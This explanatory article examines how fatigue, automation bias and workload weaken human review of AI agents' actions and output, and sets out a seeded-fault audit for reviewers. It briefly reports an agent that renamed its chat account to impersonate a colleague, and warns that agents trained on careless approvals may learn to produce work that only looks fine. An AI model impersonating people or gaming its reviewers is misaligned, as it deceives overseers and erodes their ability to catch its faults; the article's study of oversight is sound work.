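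People who approve an agent's actions have the least control over their pace. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, describes users facing hundreds of requests per session. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, so no reviewer's vigilance could have declined.

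In 31 reports, including some of those 80, requests for approval told the user too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Even an alert reviewer can't judge that code from the request alone. If reviewers miss such faults equally often in the morning and the afternoon, the auditor can't conclude anything about fatigue, because the display left out what they needed to find the faults at either time.

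Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer can't detect from any single step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. In the 95 failed runs studied, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. A language model did the analysis, so these figures are provisional. A reviewer has to remember early steps to make sense of later ones, and laboratory experiments suggest that detection falls faster when a task places demands on memory.

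Text reviewers can be short of time as well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The English mammogram results probably apply best to code reviewers who can stop when they like, and least well to people answering an agent's requests. Even code reviewers seldom get the regular feedback that English mammogram readers get. As AI systems improve, their reviewers will see fewer faults, and the prevalence effect suggests that they will then catch a smaller share of those faults.

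### Fatigue and automation bias

A reviewer of AI output may approve a faulty item because they are tired or because they trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Fatigue and automation bias both raise the approval rate, so auditors cannot tell from a rising approval rate which one is the cause.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had people steer, manage fuel and monitor the engines in a 30-minute flight simulation while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The automation failed only once. People were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing engine faults when they had manual control, which suggests that they relied on the automation too much. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, which suggests a vigilance decrement. People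 who only had to monitor the engines did equally well in both periods, so the decline may have depended on having other work to do.

Each participant had one failure to catch, so the researchers could compare groups but could not calculate a detection rate for any individual. An employer whose agent makes one serious mistake a month would have much the same difficulty measuring how often a particular reviewer catches serious mistakes.

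To separate the two causes, an auditor can vary the machine's recommendation and the time of day independently. Suppose an AI marks some replies to customers as "ready to send", and the auditor hides this label on a random half of the seeded faults. These invented detection rates show what might happen:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Label hidden | 90% | 80% |
| Label shown | 75% | 65% |

Detection is ten percentage points lower late in the day whether or not the label appears, and showing the label lowers it by 15 points at either time. If detection with the label fell to 50% late in the day, tired reviewers would be relying on the machine more than rested ones. Hiding the label doesn't remove all automation bias, though, because reviewers still know that an AI wrote the reply.

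Habit and justified trust can also raise approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure instead of growing trust. But a reviewer whose AI has improved should approve more of its output. Seeded faults help identify justified trust, because a reviewer with good reason to approve more should still catch the faulty items.

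### What researchers have measured so far

Few studies measure people who review AI output over time. The closest ones follow reviewers over months and count their approvals and comments, so they don't show how many known faults a reviewer catches at the start and end of a shift.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

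The researchers think reflexive approval explains these results better than justified trust, mainly because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to write fewer comments. But reviewers have less to comment on when they find nothing wrong, so better code would produce the same pattern. The researchers also report that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date. The two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

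The results also do not show fatigue within a day. People took a median of 3.9 hours to submit a review in the earlier half and 13.5 hours in the later half, but these figures include the time a request spent waiting.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often pull requests received a formal human review. Across 224 organisations, the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. A record that someone reviewed a change doesn't show whether they would have noticed a fault in it.

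### Flat merge and revert rates at a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

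Total volume had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

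Yet two common measures of quality barely changed. The researchers call the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged into the code, essentially flat, though they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

The merge rate says little about the quality of review because reviewers help to determine it. A team that approved everything without looking would have a very high one. Reverts are more informative, since they can reveal a fault that reviewers missed. But someone has to notice the fault and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. For every 1,000 proposed changes, roughly:

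reverts = 1,000 × prevalence × (1 − detection rate) × share of missed faults that lead to a revert

In this invented example, reviewers become much worse at catching faults while reverts stay the same:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes per 1,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| Faults that reviewers miss | 10 | 10 |
| Reverts, if half of the missed faults lead to one | 5 | 5 |

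Better code from the AI offsets worse reviewing. Reverts could also stay flat because fewer people read the code afterwards and notice problems. Even if the share of changes with a missed fault stayed constant, 3.1 times as many changes would put roughly 3.1 times as many missed faults into the product.

He and colleagues see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they rightly warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This makes it less likely that the changes introduced many bugs that were quickly discovered, but it doesn't show how well people reviewed them or whether a reviewer with twice the work got worse towards evening.

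### A model in which everyone tires

An employer without such measurements might use a model of fatigue instead. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents one called FALCON. This software decides whether an AI or a person should classify each image, and it sends fewer cases to a person who is likely to be tired.

FALCON measures workload, ρ, by the number of cases the person has decided in the session. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up:

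accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (ρ / ρ_peak)²

After the peak, it falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (ρ − ρ_mid)))

Here ρ_peak is the workload at which accuracy peaks, ρ_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets its steepness. In one of the paper's example settings, accuracy over a session of 100 cases starts at 90%, reaches 100% at the fifth case, and falls to 85% after about 37 cases and 70% at the end. Cases that the AI handles add no workload, and the person doesn't recover until the next session.

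The researchers drew the settings for these curves at random from ranges they had chosen, rather than fitting the curves to reviewers. They then tested FALCON on simulated people, and it classified images more accurately than rival methods that ignore fatigue. FALCON again did better when the researchers tried one curve based on real readers, from a 1997 mammography study in which detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 cases.

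This shows that a system can make good use of an accurate fatigue curve, but not that any particular reviewer follows one. In the much larger English study, the best estimate was a fall from 73% to about 66% over 200 cases, but the data were also compatible with no fall. FALCON's curves always decline, and because they use a single accuracy figure, they can't represent a reviewer who misses more faults but raises fewer false alarms. An employer who used these curves to set working hours would be assuming that reviewers become less accurate as they work, which is what an audit is meant to test.

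### Proposed measures and Article 14

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Catching errors is one way to do this, if the overseer can recognise the errors and act on them. They also distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from watching for patterns across many outputs. An audit of reviewers mostly concerns real-time correction, but its results may show that the employer should change the AI system or the workload.

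Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list several more specific measures:

- whether people review faster while approving as much as before, or take no longer over more complex actions
- whether they disagree with the agent less often as they tire or as its work gets more complex
- whether they look for more evidence when the stakes rise
- whether they catch errors that someone has planted in the agent's output
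- whether a later re-examination supports their decisions

Planted errors, also called seeded items, measure detection most directly. Other signs, such as review speed and how often reviewers disagree with the agent, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The English mammogram experts became 25% faster without a statistically significant loss of cancers found, and people should disagree with an agent less often if it improves. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users adjusted their checking to the stakes and the time available, and that no single behaviour consistently marked good or bad oversight. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so speed and confidence are poor substitutes for a detection rate.

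Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers may train agents on people's approvals. Careless approvals could then teach an agent to produce work that looks fine at a glance.

Employers in Europe will have a legal reason to care whether reviewers stay vigilant. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a method for measuring fatigue. Many ordinary coding and customer-service tools fall outside the high-risk category.

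The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### An audit of reviewers who each check 400 outputs a day

Suppose an AI drafts replies to an online shop's customers, and 12 reviewers approve or flag them. Each reviewer checks 200 replies before lunch and 200 after, at about a minute each. About 1% of the replies contain a fault.

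The auditor seeds eight faulty replies into each reviewer's day, four before lunch and four after, at unpredictable positions. In each half, three have ordinary faults, such as promising a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The fourth has a fault that is obvious to anyone who reads it, such as answering a different customer's question. The software keeps all eight from reaching customers.

After 17 working days, each reviewer has seen 51 ordinary faults in each half of the day, or 612 for the whole team. The earlier calculation for repeated measurements puts the chance of detecting an average fall from 90% to 80% at about 80%, even if individual declines vary by ten percentage points. Every reviewer sees the same 136 seeded replies, with half of the team seeing each reply in the morning and the other half in the afternoon.

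For every reply, the auditor should log:

- the decision, and the reason for any flag, since a flag for the wrong reason isn't a detection
- the time the reviewer opened the reply and the time they decided
- its position in the shift and the number of replies since the last break
- whether the reviewer opened the customer's order or the shop's rules
- the version of the AI and any recommendation it displayed

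Reviewers also rate their tiredness and effort separately, in the middle and at the end of each day. A second person checks every flagged reply to count false alarms, and rechecks 20 approved replies per reviewer per day. If reviewers miss 15% of real faults, this recheck will uncover only about six missed faults in 17 days. That is too few to measure a detection rate, but they may show whether the seeded faults resemble the ones reviewers really miss.

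The main comparison is between morning and afternoon detection of ordinary faults. If it falls from 90% to 80%, the other scores help to explain why. These are the results one would expect from each cause on its own:

| | Ordinary faults caught | Obvious faults caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 90% | 99% | 5% |
| Afternoon, stricter criterion | 80% | 97% | 2% |
| Afternoon, lower d' | 80% | 94% | 11% |
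| Afternoon, lapses that end in approval | 80% | 88% | 4% |

Reviewers who have adopted a stricter criterion need a reminder about when to flag. Those whose d' has fallen need more time or the refund rules on display, and those whose attention lapses need shorter sessions or a second reader. Real results may mix all three problems, so the auditor should try a remedy and keep measuring.

The log helps separate kinds of fatigue. If detection falls with each reply reviewed since the last break and recovers after the next break, more frequent breaks should help. If detection is lower all afternoon, even just after a break, the length of the day is a more likely cause. If detection is low all day but much better when the auditor hides the AI's "ready to send" label, automation bias is the better explanation, and rest won't fix it.

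If detection instead stays at 90%, the team has probably not suffered a large loss. But if individual changes vary by ten points, the 95% confidence interval will extend about seven points either way, so the auditor can't rule out a smaller loss. This result would justify keeping the present hours for reviewing replies about refunds, but not extending them or using the same hours for a team that approves an agent's access to a bank account.

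The auditor should test spare capacity only if detection holds steady while reviewers report more effort, write vaguer reasons or stop opening the rules. By the earlier estimate, such a test needs 880 faults. At two per 100 replies, that would take each of the 12 reviewers more than nine working days. The test should use copies of old replies, because it deliberately makes mistakes more likely. If extra load reduces detection much more in the afternoon than in the morning, the shop has good reason to avoid late rushes, even though detection under normal load holds steady.

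This plan requires reviewers to make many quick decisions. At the same rate, a code reviewer who checks ten changes a day would see one seeded fault a week and need about two years to see 102. A company would have to pool results from many reviewers or accept a less precise answer.

### Cost, privacy and the effect of being watched

If each of the 136 seeded replies takes half an hour to write and check, preparing them takes 68 hours. Reviewers spend another 27 hours on them, and rechecking approvals takes 68 more. The total is 163 hours, or about 12% of the time the team spends reviewing over the 17 days. That may be too much for a shop that loses a few pounds on each mistaken refund, but it would be easily justified for a company whose agents can delete customers' data. Later rounds take less time because the auditor can reuse some of the replies.

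Monitoring also intrudes on reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues call behavioural monitoring a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Cameras that record eyelids and sensors that track heartbeats intrude even more, and they can't show whether a reviewer is catching faults. They would be hard to justify in a routine audit when seeded items are a better test of that.

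The employer should also limit how it uses the logs. Fifty-one faults per half-day are far too few to show that one reviewer has declined from 90% to 80%. That would take about 199 per half-day, or 66 working days. A 17-day audit therefore gives the employer no sound statistical basis for disciplining anyone for tiring. The employer could promise in advance to report only team results to managers and to delete individual records after the analysis.

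Reviewers who know about seeded faults may search harder than usual. If the extra care improves morning and afternoon accuracy equally, the two can still be compared. But reviewers might take extra care only in the afternoon, when they know they are slipping, and the audit would then miss the vigilance loss it was meant to detect. Seeding in secret avoids this only until someone finds out, and then reviewers have reason to distrust both the audit and their employer. A better policy is to tell reviewers that seeding is permanent without telling them which items are seeded. Any extra care then becomes part of their normal work, so the results reflect how the team actually performs for as long as the seeding continues.

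Rewards create a further risk. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A reviewer with a bonus for catching seeded faults could flag every doubtful reply, or learn to recognise the auditor's writing style. Auditors would see excessive flagging in the false alarm rate, but only new seeded items, ideally by different writers, can guard against reviewers recognising the test.
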